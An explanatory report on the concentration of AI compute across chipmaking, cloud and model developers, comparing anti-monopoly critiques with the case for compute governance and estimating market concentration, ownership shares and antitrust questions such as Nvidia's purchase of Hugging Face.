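# Concentrated AI Compute as a Harm and as a Lever for Governance

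## What AI compute is and why its concentration divides opinion

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, together with the chips and data centres that supply it. Outside China, a handful of companies make or own most of what the most capable models need, and nearly all are based in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands.

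Writers on AI policy disagree about this concentration. Anti-monopoly and AI ethics writers, two overlapping groups, treat it as a core harm because it lets a few firms decide who may build AI and on what terms. Many AI safety researchers, whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI, see it as a practical opportunity because a government that wants to watch or restrain the development of dangerous models has only a few companies to deal with. They call this approach compute governance, which means using control over chips and data centres to monitor, steer or restrict AI development.

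Each side has a founding text. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) set out the anti-monopoly position for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) made the case for compute governance. Its nineteen authors came from universities, research centres and the AI company OpenAI. The two texts describe the industry in much the same way.

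### Training and inference

Developers use compute first to train a model and then to run it. During training, they feed the model a vast body of text, images or other data, and software adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds) until its predictions improve. The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single arithmetic calculation. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) counted three or four models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, including OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. Vipra and Myers West estimate that training GPT-4 probably cost more than $100 million in full, including a good deal of trial and error before the final run. Training requires thousands of chips, usually in one place and connected by very fast links, because the chips constantly exchange results.

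Inference means running the finished model, which happens every time a chatbot answers. One answer costs very little, but hundreds of millions of them can cost more than the training did. Nobody outside the companies knows precisely how costs split between training and inference. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 per cent of its workload, while Vipra and Myers West cite a large cloud provider's estimate that its business customers spent about as much on training as on inference. These estimates measure different things, the use of a provider's machines and the spending of a provider's customers, and both are several years old. Companies now treat such numbers as trade secrets.

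The distinction between training a model and running it matters to both sides. A newcomer who wants to train a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, must pay for an enormous cluster of chips before earning anything. A newcomer who only wants to sell a product can rent someone else's model, but will generally still depend on one of the large cloud companies. A training run is large, slow and hard to hide from a regulator, whereas a single copy of the finished model may need only a few dozen chips, and anyone who obtains the parameters can run it elsewhere. Safety researchers therefore focus mainly on training.

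### One chip, from machine to model

Nvidia is now shipping its Rubin chip in volume. Rubin is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip that was first developed for video games and suits AI because it carries out many calculations at the same time.

Making advanced AI chips depends on machines from ASML, a company in Veldhoven in the Netherlands. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. If one of the mirrors in these machines were the size of Germany, its biggest flaw would be less than a tenth of a millimetre high, according to Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua's *Compute and Antitrust* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Nikon and Canon, the other two major lithography firms, have not managed to bring a rival technology into operation, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*.

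The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) buys these machines and makes the part of the chip that computes. Rubin uses a "3-nanometre" process. The name refers to a generation of technology and no longer to the size of anything on the chip. Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories, but TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity at this level, according to *AI Chip Components*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. A new factory costs more than $20 billion, which largely explains why so few companies try.

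Each Rubin GPU also needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the memory and processor on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging.

Any of these stages can be a chokepoint, meaning it has so few suppliers that control over it affects everyone downstream, but the tightest one changes. According to the account accompanying Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025, memory became the main constraint during 2025, and factory capacity looks likely to tighten next. By August 2026, memory was so scarce that even Nvidia, the strongest firm in the chain, was testing versions of its next chip, Rubin Ultra, with much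 less of it (Li, *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, 2026).

Nvidia designs and sells chips but owns no chip factory, so other companies make them. It also supplies CUDA, the programming software that AI developers know best, and a developer who switches to another company's chips has to rewrite or relearn a good deal. AMD is the nearest rival in GPUs, while Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres. At the start of December 2026, Nvidia said it was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, each a cabinet the size of a large refrigerator with 72 GPUs inside, according to the Korean news report *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). At that rate, Nvidia needs 576,000 stacks of memory a month from its three possible suppliers.

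Cloud companies install the racks in data centres and rent out the computing power. The largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, known as hyperscalers; Oracle and newer specialists such as CoreWeave compete with them. Model developers come last in the chain. OpenAI and Anthropic rent vast amounts of compute (OpenAI's contract with Oracle alone is worth $300 billion), whereas Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centres.

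### The two positions

Vipra and Myers West argue that control of compute affects who can build AI, what kind of AI they build and who profits from it. A start-up that wants to train a large model must first make a deal with a cloud company that probably sells a competing one. Because compute is scarce, the cloud company can charge high prices, favour its own products and tie customers to its systems. The proceeds add to economic and political power that Vipra and Myers West consider already too large. Rules about how particular AI products behave would not reduce that power, so they conclude that governments must change the structure of the industry. The AI Now Institute put the position more bluntly in 2025, saying that AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech" and that whether ChatGPT is useful is the wrong question to ask.

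The safety argument starts from the risk that future models could help someone design a pathogen or attack critical computer systems, or could pursue goals that nobody intended. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, points out that some of these harms would be too large for anyone to compensate. Punishment after the fact is therefore not enough, and regulators cannot rely on controlling how people use a model, because thieves can copy it and run it out of sight. Regulators also have to oversee development, and compute is the easiest input to control. Data and algorithms spread easily, whereas chips are physical objects that officials can find, count and withhold, and they come from very few suppliers.

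These arguments are compatible. Someone can believe both that a few firms hold too much power over AI and that some models are too dangerous to develop unobserved. People disagree about what to do with the concentration, and the debate is harder to follow because they use "concentration" to mean different things.

### Three meanings of concentration

Sometimes "concentration" means few suppliers at one stage. ASML is the extreme case, and memory, with three makers, is a milder one.

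Sometimes concentration means that one firm operates at several stages of the supply chain. Google designs chips, runs a cloud business and develops models, which is vertical integration in the strict sense because one company owns all three operations. Contracts and investments can extend a firm's reach in a similar way, and a law that covered only ownership would not apply to most of these arrangements. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which trains its models mainly on Amazon's cloud. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and, according to the OECD, must until 2032 buy any capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell. In October 2026, *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) described billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of components, packaging and testing, through which Nvidia reserves capacity at nearly every stage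 of its supply chain. Nvidia announced two more such agreements in November.

Concentration sometimes also means that a few countries control most AI compute. The French or Kenyan government may care less about the number of American cloud companies than about the fact that they are American. Sastry and colleagues mention espionage, price rises and political interference among the risks of depending on data centres abroad.

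Concentration within one stage of the supply chain, across stages, and by country can vary independently. ASML has a monopoly at its stage but little presence at the other end of the chain, apart from a stake in the French developer Mistral. Google operates at several stages but faces competitors at each. When TSMC builds a factory in Arizona with American subsidies, production spreads to another country but not to another company. Vipra and Myers West make this point about subsidies in general, and add that when they wrote, the Arizona chips would still have to go back to Taiwan for packaging.

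Although their report describes all three kinds of concentration, its proposals mostly target firms that span several stages. It recommends separating cloud services from chip design, chips from the software that runs on them, and model development from cloud infrastructure. None of its proposals would break up ASML or TSMC, though a duty to treat all customers equally might apply to them. When Sastry and colleagues list concentration among the attractions of compute, they mean few suppliers at one stage. Their argument is much the same whether or not the owner of a data centre also develops models, so long as there are few large data centres to watch. Export controls, which both texts discuss, depend on the third kind of concentration. The United States can deny advanced chips to China because it and its allies house the firms that matter.

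Competition remedies conflict with safety governance mainly when they add suppliers to a stage that safety researchers want to use as a chokepoint. If Microsoft or Google had to separate its cloud business from its AI models, the positions of ASML and TSMC would not change, and a regulator could still work through them. Vipra and Myers West claim that separation would also benefit safety by making clear which company is responsible for each decision.

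Writers also disagree about the facts. In their chapter on risks, Sastry and colleagues write that control over computation is at present "fairly widely distributed", and warn that compute governance could centralise it by giving a state or regulator authority over everyone's compute, which companies might then capture. They acknowledge in a footnote that the supply chain for chips and large data centres is extremely concentrated, but say that existing compute providers do not seem to use their power for political or ideological ends, "though perhaps they will in the future". Anti-monopoly writers would dispute that control is widely distributed. They think providers already use their power, commercially every day and politically through lobbying, and the same paper's description of a cloud market dominated by three companies gives them some support.

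### People with both worries

The two groups overlap, most clearly in Belfield, who was a lead author of the 2024 paper on compute governance. Two years earlier, he and Hua had complained in Verfassungsblog that competition authorities were neglecting compute. Their essay relied on the same property of compute as the 2024 paper. They argued that because chips and data centres are bulky and countable, an authority can detect abuse more easily than it can with data or talent, and can order a remedy that works. Vipra and Myers West cite that essay in their chapter on antitrust, and take their count of large data centres from Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper.

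The economist Diane Coyle is another of its authors, but according to the paper, authorship does not mean agreement with every claim, so her name alone proves little. The summary by Heim and colleagues is more telling, because they wrote that compute governance can also "perpetuate existing power structures" and that readers were right to be suspicious of a paper with several co-authors from OpenAI.

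The founding texts make nearly the same point about the National AI Research Resource, an American plan to give academics and others outside the large companies access to compute. Vipra and Myers West objected that, because compute was so scarce, the plan would probably end in a contract with one of the big cloud providers. Sastry and colleagues noted of such schemes in general that credits for existing clouds are the quickest to arrange and can strengthen the largest providers.

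## Measuring how concentrated AI compute is

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. If five firms hold 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 per cent of a market, the index is 1,600 + 625 + 225 + 100 + 100 = 2,650. The index ranges from close to zero for a market of thousands of tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives large firms disproportionate weight, so the leader in this example is four times the size of either of the smallest firms but adds sixteen times as much to the index. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same figure, here a little under four.

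The current American merger guidelines date from 2023. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market that scores above 1,800 is "highly concentrated", so the example is well above the threshold. Any market with five or fewer firms is also highly concentrated, because even five equal firms score 2,000. Six equal firms score 1,667, which is below the threshold. The Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces merger law, was still relying on these guidelines for AI deals in January 2026, according to *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026).

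The line is a test for mergers, so a firm does not break the law just by growing past it on its own. When two firms merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or creates a firm with a share over 30 per cent. The companies can try to rebut this presumption. Measuring shares in AI does not show whether high shares do harm.

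### The index at each stage

| Stage | Firms counted | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | 10,000 |
| Advanced chip fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | at least 6,400, if TSMC has 80 per cent |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | at least 3,333 |
| AI chip design, including chips for the designer's own use | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei | about 4,800 |
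| AI chip design, only chips for outside buyers | Nvidia, AMD, Huawei | about 8,000 |
| Ownership of AI chips | five hyperscalers and everyone else | roughly 1,150 to 1,600 |
| Cloud rental of AI chips | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others | unknown |

Scoring the first three rows takes hardly any data. With three memory makers, the score is at least 3,333, the figure for three firms of equal size, and any inequality between them raises it. For fabrication, Epoch AI describes TSMC's share only as "the vast majority", but a firm with an 80 per cent share would alone contribute 6,400 points.

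Analysts can properly calculate concentration in chip design. Because chips differ so much in power, analysts convert them into "H100-equivalents" instead of simply counting them. They divide a chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculations, a low-precision arithmetic common in AI, by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. By this measure Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000, according to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics. Their shares of the total are 65.5, 21.6, 5.0, 4.9 and 2.9 per cent. The squares of these shares add up to about 4,800, roughly the same as in a market with two equal firms, and Nvidia alone accounts for nearly nine-tenths of that sum.

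Measured concentration depends on whether the calculation includes chips that companies design for their own data centres. In late 2025 a company could rent time on Google's or Amazon's chips but would have struggled to buy any. Leaving both firms out raises Nvidia's share to 89 per cent and the index to about 8,000. These higher figures are better for judging how much choice buyers have, while the figures that include Google and Amazon are better for judging how far the world's AI runs on one company's designs. Google's chip partner Broadcom planned to start selling Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) to outside customers such as Anthropic in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data. Those sales should bring the two sets of figures closer together.

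These shipment numbers are inexact because chip companies do not consistently publish their sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a database built from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. The top of its 90 per cent range for a given chip is typically about twice the bottom. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon. An error of that size in Amazon's 5 per cent share would barely change the index, but a similar error in Nvidia's share would change it much more.

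### Who owns the chips

The fullest account of who owns AI chips is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset launched in April 2026. Epoch AI starts with its estimates of all the AI chips that the five main designers have sold, then divides them among buyers. It assigns Google's and Amazon's chips to those two companies and Huawei's to Chinese customers as a group. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because the company rarely names its customers, but it has disclosed that its five largest accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026. Epoch AI divides that share using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each buyer's capital spending. For example, analysts had put Meta at about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2024. If that figure had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia would have received a shrinking part of Meta's capital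 spending just as Meta was building faster, so Epoch AI raised the estimate to about 13 per cent.

Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google was the largest owner, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). About three-quarters of Google's capacity came from its own TPUs, while the other four companies relied mostly on Nvidia chips.

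These figures put bounds on the index. Google's quarter contributes 625 points and Meta's share, about 11 per cent, contributes 121. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together own 35 per cent, which would add about 410 points if split evenly and about 725 if split as unevenly as possible, with one of them as big as Google. If nobody outside the five owns more than 5 per cent, all the others add at most about 150. The total therefore falls between roughly 1,150 and 1,600, below the "highly concentrated" line. If an agency treated ownership of AI chips as a market, Google could buy a company with 3 per cent of the world's total without triggering the presumption against mergers.

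The hyperscalers, the firms that anti-monopoly writers criticise most, operate at the least concentrated stage for which the index can be calculated. This weakens any case against them that rests on market share alone. Vipra and Myers West do not rely only on market share, since much of their complaint concerns firms that operate at several stages. The index measures each stage separately, so the scores in the table do not reflect Google's combined presence in chips, cloud and models.

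The index is also a poor measure for safety researchers. A regulator can count the companies it needs to deal with without an index, and five hold 71 per cent of the compute. The index almost ignores small owners, since one with 2 per cent of the compute adds only 4 points. But 2 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is 400,000. xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the world's leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 chips of about that strength. An owner too small to noticeably affect the index could therefore train a very capable model.

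The rental stage has the worst data. Epoch AI judges that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are almost certainly the three largest AI clouds, but it cannot say how they divide their chips between outside customers, their own AI laboratories and products such as search and advertising. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes business customers' use of its own Gemini models. Meta has no cloud business. The share of chips a company owns is therefore a poor guide to its share of the rental market.

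### Capital spending in 2026

Capital spending gives some idea of who will own the next few years' chips. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). These plans total about $740 billion. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Hyperscalers' capital spending quadrupled between the release of GPT-4 in 2023 and mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

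These sums include land, buildings and power equipment as well as AI chips, and a large minority of Amazon's total pays for warehouses and the like. Oracle, which leases its data centres, spends the vast majority of its capital budget on computing equipment, so comparing budgets understates how many chips it buys relative to the others.

The biggest spenders can raise their budgets without raising their shares. In the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers grew, but its revenue from other customers grew faster, so Epoch AI cut its estimate of the five companies' share of Nvidia's sales for that quarter to 53 per cent. A single quarter doesn't establish a trend, but it is a reason not to assume that the climb from 63 to 71 per cent will continue at the same pace.

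### Owning and using

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so they barely appear in a ranking of owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) ranked five leading developers by the compute they used for research, training and inference in December 2025. Its central estimates were 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX. These estimates have wide ranges. Google DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips, so OpenAI may not have been first.

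The five developers' totals add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world's compute depends on how many chips were running, since a chip can take weeks or months to start running after delivery. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the delay was three months, and 12 million if it was six. The five developers therefore used between 38 and 51 per cent. Smaller developers, people running open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download), and systems that choose which posts and advertisements to show probably account for much of the rest.

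A company can use AI chips that another company owns. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor from xAI for up to $15 billion a year. xAI still owns the chips, but Anthropic, a direct competitor, runs its models on them. Ownership data is therefore more useful for finding out which company could cut off a developer, and usage data for finding out which company is training the most powerful models. An authority that wants to inspect a training run may need both.

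AI compute is likely to become concentrated faster among users than among owners. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's probably grew faster, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If the two companies started with a combined 20 per cent share and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, their share would grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching about 80 per cent within five. Epoch AI rightly calls this illustration naïve, because the pace depends on revenue and on chip factories keeping up.

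### Countries and companies

Epoch AI's ownership data give no locations, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers individual machines and where they are. It uses company announcements, supercomputer rankings and records of well-known AI models to identify about 500 systems that opened between 2019 and early 2025. Each stood on a single campus and, when it opened, had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading system. Over that period, companies' share of the total performance of these systems rose from under 40 per cent to about 80 per cent, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent. In March 2025, about 75 per cent of the performance was in the United States and about 15 per cent was in China.

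This method's weakness is that it misses undisclosed clusters. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured only 10 to 20 per cent of the capacity that met their definition. Their data included about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, so they chose not to calculate shares for individual companies. They trust the shift from public to private ownership because it is large and because governments publicise their machines more than companies do, which means the true shift may be even larger. They are less sure about China, whose share appeared to reach 40 per cent in early 2022 and then fall, a peak that may only reflect gaps in the data.

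China's share is about 15 per cent in Pilz and colleagues' dataset but just over 5 per cent in Epoch AI's ownership estimates. The first dataset counts known machines in China in early 2025, while the second estimates all chips sold to Chinese companies by the end of that year, so the figures need not agree. Epoch AI also leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling can explain little of the gap. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of more than 100,000 smuggled Nvidia chips in 2024, and 100,000 H100s would be 0.5 per cent of the world total. Rented capacity could matter more, but Epoch AI has no figure for it.

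*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) points out that a country "having" compute can mean at least three things: the data centre is there, the data centre's owner comes from there, or the chips were designed there. A data centre near Paris that Microsoft runs on Nvidia chips is French by the first test and American by the other two. The paper covers nine large cloud providers with about 70 per cent of the global market, so it excludes private clusters such as Colossus.

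They found 225 cloud regions, which are groups of large, connected data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported that 132 of these had AI chips, and that those 132 were in only 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suited to training. An earlier study, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), called such countries the "Compute North". The "Compute South" has chips better suited to running finished models, and the "Compute Desert", which includes most of the world's countries, has no AI chips in the public cloud. On the third test, almost everyone depends on the United States, since American companies supply over 95 per cent of AI chips, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*. In the shipment figures for late 2025, American designers accounted for everything except Huawei's 2.9 per cent.

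*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* covers 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate 48 per cent of them by investment value. This is a first estimate from public information, and it uses investment as a proxy for computing power. It suggests that maps of data-centre locations considerably understate American influence. A government that pays for a data centre at home may find that the operator is subject to American law, and the US government may have some control over chips that left the country years ago.

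### Whether the structure will last

All these shares describe a market that is still changing quickly. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026), published in December, sets out four ways it might develop. They differ in how easily customers can swap one AI model for another and in how expensive a competitive model is to build.

In "Generic AI", models become cheap to build and interchangeable, like medicines after their patents expire, and the profits move to companies that build applications. In "Brent Crude AI", models are interchangeable but so expensive to produce that only a few very large companies can do it, as in the oil industry. In "Specialized Frontiers", models are cheap to build, but some lasting differences remain. General models become much alike, while firms with unusual data or close ties to an industry lead in their own fields. In "Big AI", each generation of models needs more compute,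 data and money than the last, and only the largest technology companies can keep up. Gahntz argues that, of the four, only Big AI would justify the current valuations of the leading AI laboratories.

There is evidence for more than one of these futures. The capital budgets for 2026 and the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic fit Big AI. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months, by Epoch AI's estimate in mid-2026, which fits a world in which models become interchangeable.

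The scenarios differ much less on compute than on models. Gahntz concludes that chip makers and compute providers win in all four, and that each carries a risk of excessive concentration somewhere in the industry. Even in Generic AI, where Europe's lack of leading laboratories would no longer matter much, European companies would run their models in the hyperscalers' data centres, on hardware made elsewhere.

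## Judging what harm concentrated compute does

Large profits for chip makers and cloud companies do not prove that anyone else is worse off. American courts mostly judge competition cases by whether consumers are harmed by higher prices, worse products or slower innovation. In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, the law professor Jonathan Barnett (2026) defends this "consumer welfare" standard against officials and scholars who would also protect workers and small businesses, or who object to concentrated markets on principle. Anti-monopoly writers want a broader standard. Some of the harms they describe, especially the use of wealth to gain political influence, would not count under the consumer welfare standard even if the evidence for them were good.

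### High fixed costs

A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. Suppose training costs $1 billion and serving one subscriber for a month costs $5. A company that sells 10 million subscriber-months must charge $105 for each to break even, while one that sells 200 million must charge only $10.

The same arithmetic limits how many developers can survive. If customers pay a total of $60 billion a year above running costs, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $15 billion a year, at most four can cover their costs. The real number would be lower, because competition would push down what customers pay. The market can support more developers only if customers' spending grows faster than the cost of keeping up.

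Anton Korinek, an economist, and Jai Vipra, who co-wrote the AI Now Institute's 2023 report on compute, have analysed this cost structure twice. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), they concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several, and that firms behind the frontier would compete intensely. *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) described fierce competition among the leaders and treated concentration as a future danger. It could result from economies of scale or from economies of scope, since one general model can both draft contracts and write software. The market could also "tip", with a small lead growing until one firm has most of the customers.

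The arguments in both papers rest on costs and industry structure, so they can show a tendency but not how fast it works. So far the second paper looks closer to the truth, because at least five companies were running very large AI operations at the end of 2025, more than a natural monopoly would leave.

Having few developers also saves money, because fewer companies repeat the same large training runs. But it does harm if the remaining companies raise their prices. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, who have both served as chief economist of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, modeled what happens when AI suppliers have market power. They write, as quoted in Bologa's *AI Antitrust* (2026), that such power "limits entry and variety" and does a "double harm", because it raises the price of AI and lowers the wages of the workers AI displaces.

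Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI can do a job for which a company now pays $50,000 a year, and that supplying the AI costs $5,000. With several suppliers, the price falls towards $5,000. The company can then charge its customers less, and new firms can start up cheaply and hire people. A sole supplier could charge $45,000. The worker loses the job in either case, but a sole supplier keeps most of the saving, and fewer new firms appear that might offer another job. This is a theoretical reason why market power in AI would matter more than market power in, say, printers. It does not show how much market power AI suppliers have.

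### Cloud companies that compete with their customers

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent compute to developers whose models compete with their own. Bologa reports that Gail Slater, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, worries about a dominant cloud provider favouring its own AI products through pricing, bundling or preferential access to compute. When chips are scarce, the provider can give a competitor a later delivery date without refusing it outright, and the competitor will struggle to tell whether the delay is deliberate or due to the shortage.

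Bundling is easier to observe. *Artificial Power*, a 2025 report by the AI Now Institute, cites Google as an example. In January 2025, Google added Gemini AI features to its office software for business customers and raised the price, so customers paid for the features even if they had no use for them.

Speakers at a Justice Department workshop in May 2024 disagreed about who concentrated compute would harm. Jayesh Govindarajan, a Salesforce executive, feared that exclusive deals between cloud companies and model developers would become closed "vertical stacks" and leave customers with less choice. David George, a venture capitalist, thought the cloud companies were trying to keep model development unprofitable. The department's *Promoting Competition in AI* records both as the speakers' own views. If George was right, customers would benefit from cheap models for a while, but independent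 developers would never earn enough to stop depending on a cloud company's money.

The best evidence on that dependence comes from the Federal Trade Commission, because it can compel companies to hand over information. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A year later its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment. In return, the cloud companies received equity or a share of revenue, along with certain rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money on the investor's own cloud. The cloud companies also gained access to sensitive technical and business information about competitors.

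Critics call the spending commitment circular. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer and gets $3 billion of it back as orders that cost $1.5 billion to fulfil. It has paid $2.5 billion for a stake that would cost an ordinary investor $4 billion. That advantage exists only if the machines would otherwise have stood idle. If compute is so scarce that another customer would have paid the same $3 billion, the discount vanishes, because the cloud company gave up that sale to fill the developer's orders. When critics stress both scarcity and circular spending, the first point weakens the second. Even in a shortage, however, rival clouds lose the chance to bid for the developer's business.

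The staff named three things to watch: other developers' access to compute and engineers, the cost of switching clouds, and the information advantage. They did not find that anyone had broken the law, and they did not measure any effect on prices. The worry about exclusivity has since eased. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's compute a few days after the staff report appeared, and OpenAI now has many more suppliers, including Oracle. Barnett argues that developers usually deal with several platforms, and that the deals sensibly divide the work between companies that have capital and machines and companies that know how to build models. He seems to be right about OpenAI and Anthropic, but a start-up that only one cloud company wants to work with has much less power to insist on the freedom to use others.

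Merger law has had little effect on these partnerships. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed three and blocked none, according to an AI Now Institute essay on European antitrust. It had no power to pursue Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic further, because Anthropic's British turnover was below £70 million and the two companies did not together supply a quarter of any market. It decided that Microsoft and Mistral were still separate companies. It treated Microsoft's $650 million hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, another developer, as something like a takeover, but found no material loss of competition.

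The essay concludes that market shares and turnover are the wrong measures for a young industry, and that authorities should act when giant firms use chips, data and money to occupy new markets ahead of everyone else. Its criticism of the thresholds is reasonable, since they let a multi-billion-dollar deal through because the target had few sales in Britain. But its replacement test is too loose, because almost any new product from a large company would qualify, including products customers want. The essay partly concedes this by arguing that Big Tech's record justifies special treatment.

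### Software lock-in and "open" AI

Leaving Nvidia means rewriting software built for CUDA, so Nvidia can charge extra up to roughly the cost of that work. Small buyers are affected most because they spread that cost over fewer chips. If rewriting costs $50 million, a company with 100,000 chips would pay $500 a chip to leave, while a company with 1,000 chips would pay $50,000 a chip, more than many of the chips cost. Buyers' behavior fits this pattern. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are all developing their own chips to reduce their reliance on Nvidia, according to Fortune (2026), and smaller firms have mostly stayed. The lock-in is therefore real, but the customers who matter most to Nvidia's revenue are working to reduce it.

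David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Why "open" AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that openness alone does not spread power. They examined what it changes about each part of an AI system: models, data, labour, development software and computing power. Anyone can download an open-weight model without asking a cloud company or an AI laboratory, and open models can be easier to study, reuse and adapt. But the main software frameworks came from Meta and Google, building a large model from scratch still takes resources that few organisations have, and running one for many customers takes a great deal of compute. They added that large companies can use the language of openness to argue against regulation.

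Their argument is more convincing about compute than about models. Open-weight models give users less freedom than enthusiasts promise, but that freedom is still worth something. A hospital that runs one on rented machines still needs a cloud company, but it can switch cloud companies without changing models, and no developer can withdraw the model or raise its price.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

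On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, which runs the best-known website for publishing and downloading open models, for $12.93 billion. According to Nvidia, the site holds over 3 million models and is used by more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies. The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of about $150 million. In 2025 Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, reportedly to avoid having a single dominant investor, according to Fortune (2026). Before the deal, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI", according to HotHardware's *It's Official*.

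Nvidia's motive is to find other buyers as its largest customers design their own chips, and people who run open-weight models are an obvious group. The suspected harm is to rival chips, which become attractive only when developers can run popular models on them without trouble. Many developers rely on Hugging Face's site and software libraries to do so. As Hugging Face's owner, Nvidia could make its own hardware the default, support it first, and let the code for AMD's chips fall out of date, all without banning rival chips.

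The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). The department also has an older investigation, which began under President Biden, into Nvidia's deals, investments and sales methods. Officials want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from Groq, a chip start-up, as 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. That would be textbook tying, which means using a scarce product to sell a less scarce one, but the investigation doesn't prove that Nvidia did it.

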